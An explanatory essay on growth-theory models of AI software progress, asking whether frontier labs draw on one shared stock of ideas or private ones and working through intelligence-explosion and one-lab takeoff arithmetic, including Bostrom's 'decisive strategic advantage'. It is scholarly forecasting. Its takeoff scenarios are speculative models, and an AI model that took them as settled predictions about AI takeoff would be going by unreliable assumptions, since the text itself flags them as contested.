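# Shared ideas or private know-how: what models of AI software progress assume about knowledge at rival labs

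## Ideas as an input to AI research

AI software progress is the part of AI progress that comes from better network architectures, training procedures, data, and ways of using trained models, rather than from more or faster chips. Economists and AI forecasters describe it with equations from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why living standards rise over decades. In these equations, new ideas come from research effort and from the ideas researchers already have. The modellers mostly want to know what would happen if AI systems did the work of human AI researchers (automated research), and whether progress would then keep speeding up on its own.

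A handful of companies, the frontier labs, train the most capable AI models and do much of the research behind them. These labs compete and publish less than they used to. Most equations for AI software progress nevertheless include a single stock of ideas that every lab can use. Whether that makes sense depends on two properties of ideas that growth theorists carefully distinguished.

### Nonrival, but sometimes excludable

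A good is rival if one person's use of it interferes with another's, as with a parking space. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. The economist Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) bases its theory of growth on the observation that ideas are nonrival but can be excludable. Any number of people can use a design at once without using it up, but whether its owner can withhold it depends on technology and the law. One of Romer's examples is computer code, which costs almost nothing to copy but which a firm can withhold through encryption or a ban on copying.

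Because ideas are nonrival, doubling every input to production, including the work of developing ideas, more than doubles output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no more engineering, because both factories can use the same design. If it had spent 20,000 hours on engineering and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original storage.

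Increasing returns are hard to reconcile with perfect competition. If rivals can copy the drive freely, competition pushes its price down to the cost of making one more, and the revenue pays for the factory and the workers but leaves nothing for the engineers. Earlier growth models avoided this problem by treating technology as a free public good that improved for unexplained reasons or that the government supplied. Romer thought that most designs come from firms seeking a profit, so a firm must be able to keep part of the benefit, at least by charging more than the drive costs to make. He therefore described technology as a nonrival, partially excludable good. Nonrivalry lets the stock of ideas grow without limit and benefit everyone who has access to it, and partial excludability gives firms a reason to add to it.

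In Romer's model, ideas are "partially" excludable in the sense that they are fully excludable as products and not excludable at all as inputs to further research. The inventor of a patented widget can stop other firms from making it, but not from learning from the patent application while they design something else. This fits patents well because they are published, but it fits secrecy badly. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, mentions trade secrets alongside patents as a way of making ideas partially excludable, but a trade secret leaves rivals nothing to read. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train a model and tells nobody withholds the method from its rivals' research as well as their products.

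### The equation and its symbols

In Romer's model the number of new ideas per year is proportional to the number of researchers and also to the number of existing ideas. The growth rate of the stock is then proportional to the number of researchers: twice as many researchers, twice the growth rate, permanently. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that this does not fit the record of the industrialised countries, where research had expanded for decades and growth had not sped up to match. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model, and his equation is now the usual starting point:

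dA/dt = theta × R^lambda × A^phi

A is the idea stock, the accumulated knowledge that research builds on, and dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it. R is research effort. In a model of a whole economy, R is the number of researchers, sometimes adjusted for their skill. In a model of AI software, it is the combined input of researchers, AI labour and the compute used in experiments. Theta is a positive constant that sets the general productivity of research.

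Lambda measures how many more ideas a larger research effort produces at a given moment. When lambda is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. When it is below 1, they find fewer than that, for example because several teams make the same discovery.

Phi measures the net effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones. Past discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, which raises phi. They can also use up the easy finds, which lowers it. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls these effects standing on shoulders and fishing out. Romer's original equation is the special case where lambda and phi both equal 1. Jones assumes phi is below 1.

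Even a positive phi is compatible with research getting harder, in the sense that matters for growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the stock:

(dA/dt)/A = theta × R^lambda / A^(1 − phi)

As long as phi is below 1, a larger A makes the right-hand side smaller, so constant effort produces a smaller percentage improvement each year. Computer chips are the classic example. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year for about four decades, but by the end of that period each doubling took some 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s. From such data, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts 1 − phi at about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole (taking lambda as 1 for the economy). That makes phi roughly 0.8 for chips and −2 for the economy. Because these values differ so much, an estimate of phi for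 one technology may not apply to another.

Steady growth follows from the growth-rate equation in a few lines. Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate, g_R. For A to grow at a constant rate too, the numerator R^lambda and the denominator A^(1 − phi) must grow equally fast. The numerator grows at lambda × g_R and the denominator at (1 − phi) × g_A, where g_A is the growth rate of the stock. Setting the two equal gives

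g_A = [lambda / (1 − phi)] × g_R = r × g_R

The fraction in brackets is r, the return to research. The path is stable because if A gets ahead of it, the denominator outgrows the numerator and growth slows, and if A falls behind, growth picks up. If lambda is 0.8 and phi is 0.6, r is 2, and effort that grows by 10% a year produces ideas that grow by 20% a year. If effort stops growing, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero. On the steady path, A is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r, so 1% more cumulative effort yields about r per cent more A in the long run.

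### From economies to AI software

Romer's A was a count of designs, but in later work it became a measure of productivity. Jones and his co-authors then fitted the equation to single technologies such as chips, crops and medical treatments, which made it natural to ask whether it also applied to AI algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) trace the AI models back to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on what happens to growth when machines help produce ideas, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff. Their own sequence of models begins with the 1995 equation.

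They measure A by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, A has doubled. One simple version of the measure uses the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text. By that version, they estimate that efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, doubling roughly every nine months. This is close to an older estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, cited in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months.

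Growth in A on the usual measure probably understates software progress as a user would understand it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates efficiency improvements, which do the same thing with less compute, from capability improvements, which do something no earlier system did. Nobody has a good way to measure how much A rose when OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. The two kinds of improvement do overlap, because a lab can use the compute it saves to train a larger, more capable model. But estimates for bare models also miss the techniques that labs apply after the main training run, some of which improve performance on particular tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

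### When AI does the research

In Jones's economy research effort comes from outside the equation: population grows, and so does the number of researchers. Automated research changes this, because the researchers are now themselves a product of the ideas. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Strictly, this needs the cost of running a model to fall as fast as the cost of training one, and Forethought assumes that it does, taking a doubling time of about six months for both. Effort is then proportional to the stock, R = k × A, where k depends on the number of chips, and the equation becomes

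dA/dt = theta × k^lambda × A^(lambda + phi)

The growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(lambda + phi − 1). If lambda + phi is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, even without new chips or people. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is less than 1, each improvement still helps with the next one, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty, and the growth rate falls toward zero.

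When phi is below 1, the condition lambda + phi > 1 is equivalent to r > 1, because r is lambda divided by 1 − phi. (When phi is 1 or more, r no longer has a sensible meaning, but the sum exceeds 1 for any positive lambda.) With lambda at 0.8 and phi at 0.6, as before, the sum is 1.4 and each doubling of A takes about 24% less time than the last. If the first doubling after automation took six months, infinitely many doublings would take about two years in total. In reality something would stop the process earlier, and Jones notes that if there is a best possible idea, the process reaches it in finite time and goes no further. With lambda at 0.5 and phi at 0.3, r is about 0.7 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

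Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation does not guarantee runaway progress, because ideas may get harder to find quickly enough to prevent it. This contradicts the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Full automation is not necessary either. In a version that Jones works through, machines do a share of the research tasks and the stock of machines grows along with the economy. Growth then explodes once that share reaches 1 − phi, which would be two-thirds of the tasks if phi were one-third. He also notes that computers, lasers and the internet have been automating parts of research for a century, yet American growth has not accelerated.

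The derivation also assumes that compute is not a bottleneck. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If experiments and thinking are poor substitutes for each other, a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same hardware would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments, and R would rise by far less than A. Forethought treats this as one of the two main obstacles to runaway progress, along with the months a large training run takes, and believes more efficient algorithms could ease both.

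The steady-growth formula suggests a way to test whether AI software meets the condition. Since r equals g_A divided by g_R, one can compare the growth rate of software with the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Forethought did this and concluded that r is probably above 1. The comparison only makes sense if g_R measures growth in the same effort that produced the ideas counted in g_A.

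### Whose stock of ideas?

A model of the world economy includes all the researchers and all the ideas they use, which is harder to achieve for any smaller unit. In 2004, Jones warned against applying his equation to a single country. Taiwan, for example, benefits from ideas created around the world, so its own population is a poor guide to its growth. In 2021 he made the same point about Luxembourg and Singapore. A frontier lab is in some ways like a small country. It has its own researchers, but the equation doesn't specify whether A, the knowledge that makes them productive, is the whole field's or only the lab's.

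When Romer derived his equation, he started with a single researcher who has access to some portion of the total stock of knowledge, and gave that portion its own symbol. He then assumed that everyone engaged in research has free access to the whole stock, which let him add up the researchers and use a single A for the total. He acknowledged that one could make other assumptions about secrecy and property rights. He justified free access as feasible because knowledge is nonrival, so all researchers can use it at the same time.

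Nonrivalry makes it feasible for every lab to use the same idea, but it doesn't mean that they all do. A training method that a lab keeps on its own servers is as nonrival as one that it posts online. Every other lab could use it without limiting the first lab's use, but none of them does. Secrecy can also be profitable. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, a list of abstracts on his website, describes his work with Chris Tonetti on data, another nonrival good. In that work, firms that fear being displaced by competitors may hoard the data they own, even where society would gain a good deal from wider use.

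A model that uses one equation for several labs treats ideas as nonexcludable, meaning that every lab can use them, even if the text doesn't say so. The alternatives are to give each lab its own stock of ideas or to let ideas pass partly between labs. Romer describes a precedent for partial sharing, a 1979 paper by Zvi Griliches that divided the benefits of research into an excludable part and a nonexcludable part that was a by-product of the first. A lab that automated its research would raise the productivity of its rivals' researchers along with its own if labs had free access to each other's ideas, but only its own if ideas were completely secret.

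## The view that all labs draw on one shared stock

Romer assumed that every researcher has free access to everything already known. For AI labs, this means that an idea found at one lab also makes researchers at every other lab more productive. The assumption is not literally true, since each frontier lab has useful methods that its rivals lack. A more defensible version is that ideas spread quickly compared with the years a forecast covers, so treating the spread as instant adds little error.

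### Why ideas might spread quickly

An AI method is often much easier to state than to find. In 2022, researchers at the AI lab DeepMind published experiments on how to divide a fixed training budget between the size of a language model and the amount of text it learns from. They concluded that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every parameter (adjustable number) it has. A rival can use that ratio without repeating the experiments.

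Many other building blocks of today's language models became public in the same way. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that nearly all of these models use. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from the compute and data used to train it. A company that starts a lab today can use all of this for free. These examples don't show that labs publish most of their ideas, though, because they leave out the ideas that labs kept secret.

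Labs hire from the same pool of researchers, so ideas also move between them when people change jobs. A researcher who leaves every file behind can still remember which approaches worked. That knowledge is often valuable because it can save new colleagues most of the search, even if they have to rebuild the details themselves. A method therefore stays secret only if everyone who has worked on it keeps it secret, including those who later leave.

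The economist Robin Hanson argued for something close to this view in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that a single AI project could overtake all others by improving itself. Hanson expected innovations to spread through an economy of many projects, which would then advance roughly together. The debate took place years before frontier labs began training language models, so it was about how innovations spread in general rather than among these labs in particular.

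### Adding up everyone's effort

If there are n labs and R_i is the research effort of lab i, the shared-stock version of Jones's equation is

dA/dt = theta × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n)^lambda × A^phi

Only the labs' total effort matters. A thousand researchers at one lab find as many ideas as a hundred researchers at each of ten labs, and all ten labs end up with the same A. Lambda still allows for duplicated work, but the amount of duplication depends only on total effort. In practice it probably also depends on who can see whose results. Researchers at one lab can tell each other when an experiment fails, while researchers elsewhere may never hear of it and run it again. Researchers mostly publish what worked, so labs would repeat many failed experiments even if they published every success.

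Adding up research effort across labs also requires deciding whether to count only the few frontier labs or everyone who works on AI software. In a March 2025 Forethought paper on whether automated research would set off an intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson guess that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of AI software research, but that the vast majority of them are not working on state-of-the-art capabilities. The choice changes how important any one lab looks. A lab with 2,000 researchers would supply 1% of the effort in a field of 200,000 people, but 20% if only 10,000 of them counted.

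### What the models assume about access

The clearest example of a single stock is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy in which spending on AI leads to automation, automation raises output, and some of the extra output goes back into AI. Its software stock, S, is the number of "effective" operations that one real computer operation is worth, which is algorithmic efficiency under another name. It grows according to

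(dS/dt)/S = theta × S^(−phi_S) × I^lambda

where I is total spending on software research. This is Jones's growth-rate equation in different notation, with phi_S standing for 1 − phi. A dollar counts the same whichever lab spends it.

Access to the shared stock, S, is unrestricted. In *GATE*, a software advance improves all the world's AI chips, including those already installed, while a hardware advance improves only chips bought afterwards. The model has one "largest training run", with no rival. Its software assumption would hold in the real world only if every chip owner switched to the best known methods as soon as anyone found them.

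Epoch chose this setup for convenience. An imaginary social planner, rather than companies, decides how much the world invests, aiming to maximise the value of a representative household's consumption over time. Epoch wanted to avoid "making potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", especially in the markets for developing and deploying AI, and it leaves the market for hardware and software ideas to later work. A planner who controls everything has no reason to hide ideas, so the model doesn't include secrecy.

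*GATE* has an optional setting for one consequence of sharing, which is that whoever pays for research tends to invest too little when others get part of the benefit. Romer's patent holders are in this position, because other researchers learn from their designs without paying. The setting lets a user specify how much of the benefit the planner overlooks, and the planner then spends less on research than would be best for society. But the setting changes only how much research takes place, and any resulting ideas still go to everyone.

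In its March paper, Forethought assumes a single stock of knowledge but doesn't make it part of a theory of competition. It illustrates its argument with a toy model in which AI researchers write "papers", and progress depends only on how many papers exist. At the start, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the last, the doublings speed up so much that the model reaches infinitely many after eight months.

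The toy model has only one group of researchers on one set of chips, so it leaves out sharing between labs. Suppose instead that two labs each start with enough hardware for one AI researcher. If they read each other's papers and never duplicate work, they reach the first doubling after one month instead of two, and the whole process takes four months instead of eight. If they share nothing, each lab needs the full eight months and makes the same discoveries as the other.

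When Forethought moves from its toy model to data, it measures research effort by the number of human researchers in the whole field, a natural choice because researchers who publish can be counted. An appendix defends the general relationship, in which each doubling of cumulative research brings a fixed number of doublings in software. It does so partly by comparing AI with the whole economy and with industries such as aerospace and shipbuilding, where costs fall steadily as firms produce more. None of this is evidence that rival labs share their ideas. The industrial comparison may even suggest that they don't fully share them, because the appendix notes that people often attribute those falling costs to what workers and organisations learn on the job, and some of that learning stays inside the firm.

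The policy proposals in the same paper are hard to reconcile with a fully shared stock. Forethought suggests that companies could agree not to build systems that would speed up software progress "across the entire field of research" beyond some threshold, such as five times the recent pace, without specific precautions. This proposal is consistent with a single stock. But Forethought also wants each company to have assurance that no rival is developing superhuman AI too quickly, because such a rival might pull far ahead with little warning. If every idea were available to everyone, a rival could do that only by having many more chips or by putting new ideas to use much faster.

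Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, August 2025) combines a single-company scenario with an estimate that assumes shared knowledge. In the scenario, an AI developer internally deploys AI systems that fully automate its research, while the compute it uses for research stays constant. The model has one stock of software and no rivals, so on its own it could describe a lab that keeps everything to itself. But the paper estimates the return to research from the same kind of evidence as the March paper, the growth of the whole population of human researchers, and this makes sense only if those researchers were all adding to one stock.

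One of the arguments in the August paper shows the same mixture. To judge how much automation would speed up progress, Forethought asks readers to imagine the reverse, with 30 times fewer researchers at frontier labs, each thinking 30 times more slowly. This thought experiment slows down all the frontier labs, whereas the scenario speeds up only one. The two match only if that developer was already doing nearly all the research that mattered, or if its rivals automate at the same time. The four limitations listed in the paper's summary include the assumption that progress follows smooth trends and the absence of compute growth, but not the omission of rivals.

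Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, which these papers build on, covers more of the economy around the labs. According to Forethought, it includes hardware research, rising spending on chips, and partial automation of research. The later models cover less in order to treat software progress after full automation in more detail.

### If one lab automates first

Suppose one lab automates its research while the others carry on as before. Let s be its share of the field's research effort, and let m be the factor by which automation multiplies its own effort. The other labs still supply 1 − s, and the automated lab now supplies s × m, so total effort changes by a factor of

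1 − s + s × m

If a lab that supplies 25% of the field's effort increases its effort fivefold while the other labs change nothing (s = 25%, m = 5), the field's total effort doubles, since 0.75 + 1.25 = 2. That lab now supplies 62.5% of all effort, but its algorithmic efficiency grows at the same rate as the other labs'.

How much the field speeds up depends heavily on s:

| Lab's share of effort before automation | Field's total effort if the lab multiplies its own by 5 | Multiple the lab needs to double the field's effort |
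|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 times | 3 |
| 25% | 2.0 times | 5 |
| 10% | 1.4 times | 11 |
| 5% | 1.2 times | 21 |

If lambda is below 1, the rate of progress rises proportionally less than effort. Forethought uses 0.6 for researchers working in parallel, so doubling effort makes progress only about 50% faster.

A limited supply of chips reduces the effect further. The August paper's central assumption is that research effort is proportional to the square root of cognitive labour times the square root of compute for experiments. A lab that gets five times the labour but no more chips therefore raises its effort to only about 2.2 times its previous level. If it started with a quarter of the field's effort, the field's total effort rises by about 31%. The increase would be smaller still if labs were mainly short of chips rather than researchers.

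This gives sceptics of one-lab takeoffs a fairly strong argument. For one lab's automation to matter to the field, the lab must multiply its effort enough to rival everyone else's combined effort. Even then, a single jump in effort speeds up progress only temporarily, and growth returns to its old rate unless effort starts to grow faster than before. On the steady path, A is proportional to effort raised to the power r, so permanently doubling effort eventually makes A 2^r times as high as it would have been. If r is 1, that is one extra doubling, or about eight months of progress at the rate Epoch estimated for 2012 to 2023.

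The effort-share calculation is weak because it assumes that effort jumps once and then resumes its old growth. If AI does all of the lab's research, better algorithms let the same chips do more of it, so the lab's effort rises with A. Suppose the field's total effort was 1 before automation, and that afterwards the automated lab supplies 1.25 and the other labs 0.75. Once A has doubled, the automated lab supplies 2.5 and the total is 3.25. Once A is eight times its starting level, the lab supplies 10 and the others only 7% of the total. From there, the field behaves much as if all research were automated, and progress accelerates if lambda + phi is greater than 1. (If chips are a bottleneck, effort rises more slowly than A and the condition is harder to meet.) The calculation therefore shows that progress would start more slowly than the lab's own multiplier suggests, but not that it would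 fizzle out.

If all labs draw on one shared stock of ideas, an explosion in software progress that begins at one lab spreads to the others. They soon contribute almost none of the new ideas but still receive all of them. They might not stay behind in automation either. The methods for building an AI researcher are also in the shared stock, so any lab with enough chips could build one. If only one lab has automated research for a long time, the cause must be something other than a lead in ideas, such as a shortage of chips elsewhere or rivals who are slow to use what they know.

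### Where a lead could still come from

A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, and it is a rough guide to the model's capability. If every lab has the same algorithmic efficiency, a lab with twice the training compute of another has twice the effective compute, both before and after automation, no matter how many of the new ideas are its own.

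On the shared-stock view, faster progress shortens the time between labs but doesn't change the ratio between them. Forethought estimates that effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, a rival with half the leader's compute reaches the leader's current level in just under four months, and one with a tenth takes a year. If automated research sped this up to tenfold every two months, those gaps would shrink to about 18 days and two months.

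Labs can also differ in how quickly they put an idea to use. The most powerful models take months to train, and a lab cannot easily change a model's basic design halfway through. Suppose two labs know all the same methods, but one starts a training run three months after the other and uses what the field has learned since. If A doubles every eight months, the later model is trained about 30% more efficiently. In the March paper, Forethought guesses that automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. If it fell to one month, the later model would be trained about eight times as efficiently. The advantage would keep switching between the labs, however, as each started a new run. It would also shrink if labs used some of their efficiency gains to make training faster, as Forethought expects them to.

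Sharing also makes it hard to explain why labs spend so much on research. If all ideas reached everyone at once, a lab that did no research would have the same A as its rivals and could spend the money on chips. Labs may still need good researchers to understand and apply what others find. But the frontier labs have also been publishing less, and a lab would have little reason to keep its methods secret if it expected its rivals to have them almost at once anyway.

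## The view that each lab builds on its own private stock

A lab that spends effort on secrecy presumably expects it to work. On the private-stock view it does work: what a lab learns stays with that lab, and its researchers build mainly on what they and their colleagues have found. Each lab i then has its own idea stock, A_i, and Jones's equation applies to each lab separately:

dA_i/dt = theta × R_i^lambda × A_i^phi

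R_i is the lab's own research effort, and the equation has no term for what happens at other labs. Ten labs with a hundred researchers each no longer make as much progress as one lab with a thousand, because each must discover the same things for itself.

### Why know-how might stay inside a lab

Much of what makes a training run succeed is harder to describe than the transformer. The lab has to decide which text to keep, how to filter it, in what proportions to mix it, how to adjust the training settings as the run goes on, and what to do when the run becomes unstable. It could publish all this, but it would gain nothing by doing so, and a rival who learned only half of it might get less than half of the benefit.

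Some of this knowledge isn't written down, even inside the lab. The software that spreads one training run over tens of thousands of chips contains years of fixes, and the people who made them know why each one is there. A researcher who leaves can't take the code, and she probably understands only her own part of it well.

Other knowledge takes a lot of compute to check. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write that methods suited to a model the size of GPT-2 might be bad for one the size of GPT-4. A small company can read about a promising method and still not know whether it works at frontier scale. In one of their models, the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, times a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If research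 compute is a third of training compute, the lab can run a third of one full-size experiment. If tests a thousand times smaller are just as informative, it can run about 333 of them. A lab with a tenth of the research compute, testing for the same frontier size, can run about 33.

This protects the leading labs much better from small companies and universities than from each other, because a rival of similar size can pay for the same tests. All three arguments show that copying takes some resources, but the private-stock equation holds only if copying an idea takes about as many resources as finding it again.

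### Who has argued for it

The oldest argument for one project pulling ahead was that AI systems are incompatible, and it had little to do with secrecy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the blog posts of a 2008 disagreement in which Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, claimed that the improvements an AI makes to itself "are likely to stay local". He argued that AI systems were built too differently to share them. Programmers could buy databases of chess games, but they could not buy what another chess program had learned and plug it into their own. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it in its own internal terms, and even two copies of the same program would need a special language to trade what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought the same barrier would apply to changes in an AI's code.

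He made an exception for general algorithms, which might be worth selling. But few algorithms were in wide use, and an AI that could understand and adapt another's algorithm would already be able to do AI research. He thought the rapid self-improvement should have begun somewhere by then.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with a great variety of designs and then converge, and that commercial developers try much harder than academics to match standards and share sources. He thought the disagreement came down to how AI systems improve. If they improve mostly by accumulating content that fits common standards, a whole industry can grow quickly without any one project getting far ahead. If they improve through deep insights about architecture, one project might get far ahead, but it would need a great many of them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would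 multiply it by about a million, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough.

Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky on convergence. Because labs settled on the transformer, researchers can take a change that helped one model and try it on another. The stock in Jones's equation consists of methods, which people can pass on without merging two models. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later post that scores the two men's predictions, defends part of Yudkowsky's case by arguing that one language model can be trained on another's outputs, but two models have no real way to exchange internal knowledge. That may be right, but it would not stop people from sharing methods.

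So if the stocks are private today, secrecy has to be the reason. Hanson's list of what affects whether one competitor beats the rest included leaks, which let rivals copy the best competitor and narrow its lead. He believed that farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily. Commenting on the list, Yudkowsky added that competitors who see themselves as racing for a single prize are less likely to share information.

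In one chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether a single project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. He compares the time an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with the leading project's head start over its nearest rival. If the transition takes a few weeks and the rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes ten years, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time. Secrecy matters in this argument because it determines how far behind the rival is.

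Benjamin Hoffman's blog post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* starts from a simple model in the same book, in which the rate of improvement is the work put into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. When the system does the work itself, its intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to I raised to some power. This is the equation for automated research, with lambda + phi as the power. Hoffman objects that the model treats the system as isolated. An AI project can also earn money and buy what it needs, and if that is faster, its progress depends on the progress of the whole economy. What it can buy therefore matters. If algorithms are shared or anyone can license them, a competitor can assemble a cutting-edge AI whenever it is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely. If the leading projects keep their algorithms secret, the foremost one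 could at some point be well ahead of the next.

He then supposes that hardware, H, is for sale and software, S, is not, and sets

I = S^a × H^b

The project divides its effort between improving its own algorithms and earning money for hardware. Whatever the price of hardware, the best share for algorithms is a/(a + b), which is half when the two exponents are equal. Growth is exponential if a + b is 1, slower than exponential if it is less, and explosive if it is more. A project that borrows heavily puts all of its own work into algorithms, since the loans can buy hardware but not software.

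So a lab can trade with the whole economy and still depend on itself for its software. Hoffman's model assumes that the lab must do so, since the model includes only one project and rules out buying algorithms. Two labs with different secrets would often both gain from swapping them, but the model doesn't allow this.

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the unpublished methods of American labs were worth as much as a far larger computing cluster, and that the labs guarded them so badly that China could steal them. The second claim weakens the idea of a private stock, because methods that are so easy to steal are not very private.

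In January 2025, after a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled American AI firms, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei defended American limits on chip sales to China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Because AI systems can eventually help to make better ones, he writes, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). Writers on this subject often quote the phrase, and Whitfill and Wu present it as an industry view of the intelligence explosion. But Amodei is describing a lead held by the United States and its allies, which comes from having millions of chips that China lacks, and he presents the durable advantage only as a possibility. Another passage, excerpted by Willison (2025) in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, describes "the field" as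 constantly coming up with ideas that make models more efficient, which sounds more like a shared stock than a private one. The two passages are consistent if ideas pass fairly freely between American labs and slowly to Chinese ones, so that the private stock belongs to a group of countries.

### Whitfill and Wu's equation

None of these authors wrote an equation with a separate stock for each of several labs. Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale did. For lab i in year t, they write

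dA_it/dt = theta × A_it^phi × F(K_it, L_it)^lambda

K is the compute the lab uses for research, L is its cognitive labour, and the function F combines the two into research effort. The equation has no term for ideas found at other labs. Whitfill and Wu don't argue for leaving it out, since their question is whether a shortage of chips would stop automated research from accelerating.

Whether growth in A explodes depends on sigma, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace compute with labour. Once AI can do the research, labour is the lab's human staff plus its AI researchers, whose number is A times the lab's compute for running models, divided by the compute that one AI researcher needs. When sigma is above 1, labour can substitute for compute, and growth in A explodes if lambda + phi is greater than 1. When sigma is below 1, the fixed supply of research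 compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth then explodes only if phi itself is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

To estimate sigma, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. (The years they list for each lab add up to 25.) They assume that a lab picks the cheapest mix of compute and staff for whatever amount of research it wants to do. It follows that

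ln(K_it/L_it) = sigma × ln(w_it/p_it) + a constant

where w is the wage and p the price of compute. If labs bought much more compute per employee as compute got cheaper relative to staff, sigma is high.

In this version they estimate sigma at 2.58, so labour and compute substitute easily. When they replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimate falls to −0.10, which the theory doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. They can't say which version is right. The data are also rough, because they assume research compute is a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. When they change how they calculate compute prices as a check, the first estimate drops to 0.89. They describe their checks as qualitatively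 similar to the main results, but an estimate below 1 means that labour and compute are complements rather than substitutes.

The regression can't show whether the stocks are private, because A, phi, lambda and theta don't appear in it. A better algorithm makes the lab's whole research effort more productive without changing the cheapest mix of chips and people, so A cancels out. If Whitfill and Wu had assumed a single A for all four labs, they would have run the same regression on the same 27 observations and got the same sigma.

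They do include firm fixed effects, meaning that each lab gets its own constant. These absorb any difference between labs that lasts through the whole period, such as one lab always using more compute per employee or always counting more sales staff in its headcount. They don't absorb changes over time within a lab, such as a growing share of product staff, or changes that affect every lab at once, such as a published method that makes large experiments more worthwhile everywhere. A constant for each year could absorb the changes shared by all labs, but four labs and 27 observations provide little data for estimating these extra constants. Even in a regression that included A, a lab's constant could account for steady learning from rivals but not for learning that speeds up or dwindles.

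### How far apart labs would drift

The equation has definite consequences once AI does all the research. Suppose that each lab's compute is fixed and chips are not a bottleneck, so that R_i = k_i × A_i, where k_i is proportional to lab i's compute. Then

dA_i/dt = theta × k_i^lambda × A_i^(lambda + phi)

A lab's pace depends only on its compute and the level it has reached. Two labs with the same compute therefore pass through the same levels at the same pace, and a lab that is three months behind stays three months behind. This holds for every value of r. The efficiency gap, the ratio between the two labs' A at one moment, can still change, because the leader may make a little progress in three months or a lot. The table compares two labs with equal compute, three months apart, on paths where the first doubling takes six months. The left column uses lambda = 0.5 and phi = 0.3, and the right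 column uses lambda = 0.8 and phi = 0.6, as in the two earlier examples.

| Months since the leader automated | Efficiency gap, r about 0.7 | Efficiency gap, r = 1 | Efficiency gap, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 50 |

If r is below 1, the ratio between leader and follower slowly falls towards 1, because each month adds a smaller percentage than the last. If r is above 1, the ratio grows without limit, but nearly all of the growth comes at the end, so at 18 months the follower would still look like a close competitor. Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the length of the climb follows from the same arithmetic.

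Labs with different amounts of compute drift apart even when r is below 1, though only up to a limit. Before automation, a lab with twice the research effort ends up with 2^r times the efficiency. After automation, the higher efficiency also lets the lab's chips do 2^r times as much research, which raises efficiency again by a power of r², and so on. The powers add up to

r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r)

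Solving the equation directly gives the same result. When lambda + phi is below 1,

A_i^(1 − lambda − phi) = starting value + (1 − lambda − phi) × theta × k_i^lambda × t

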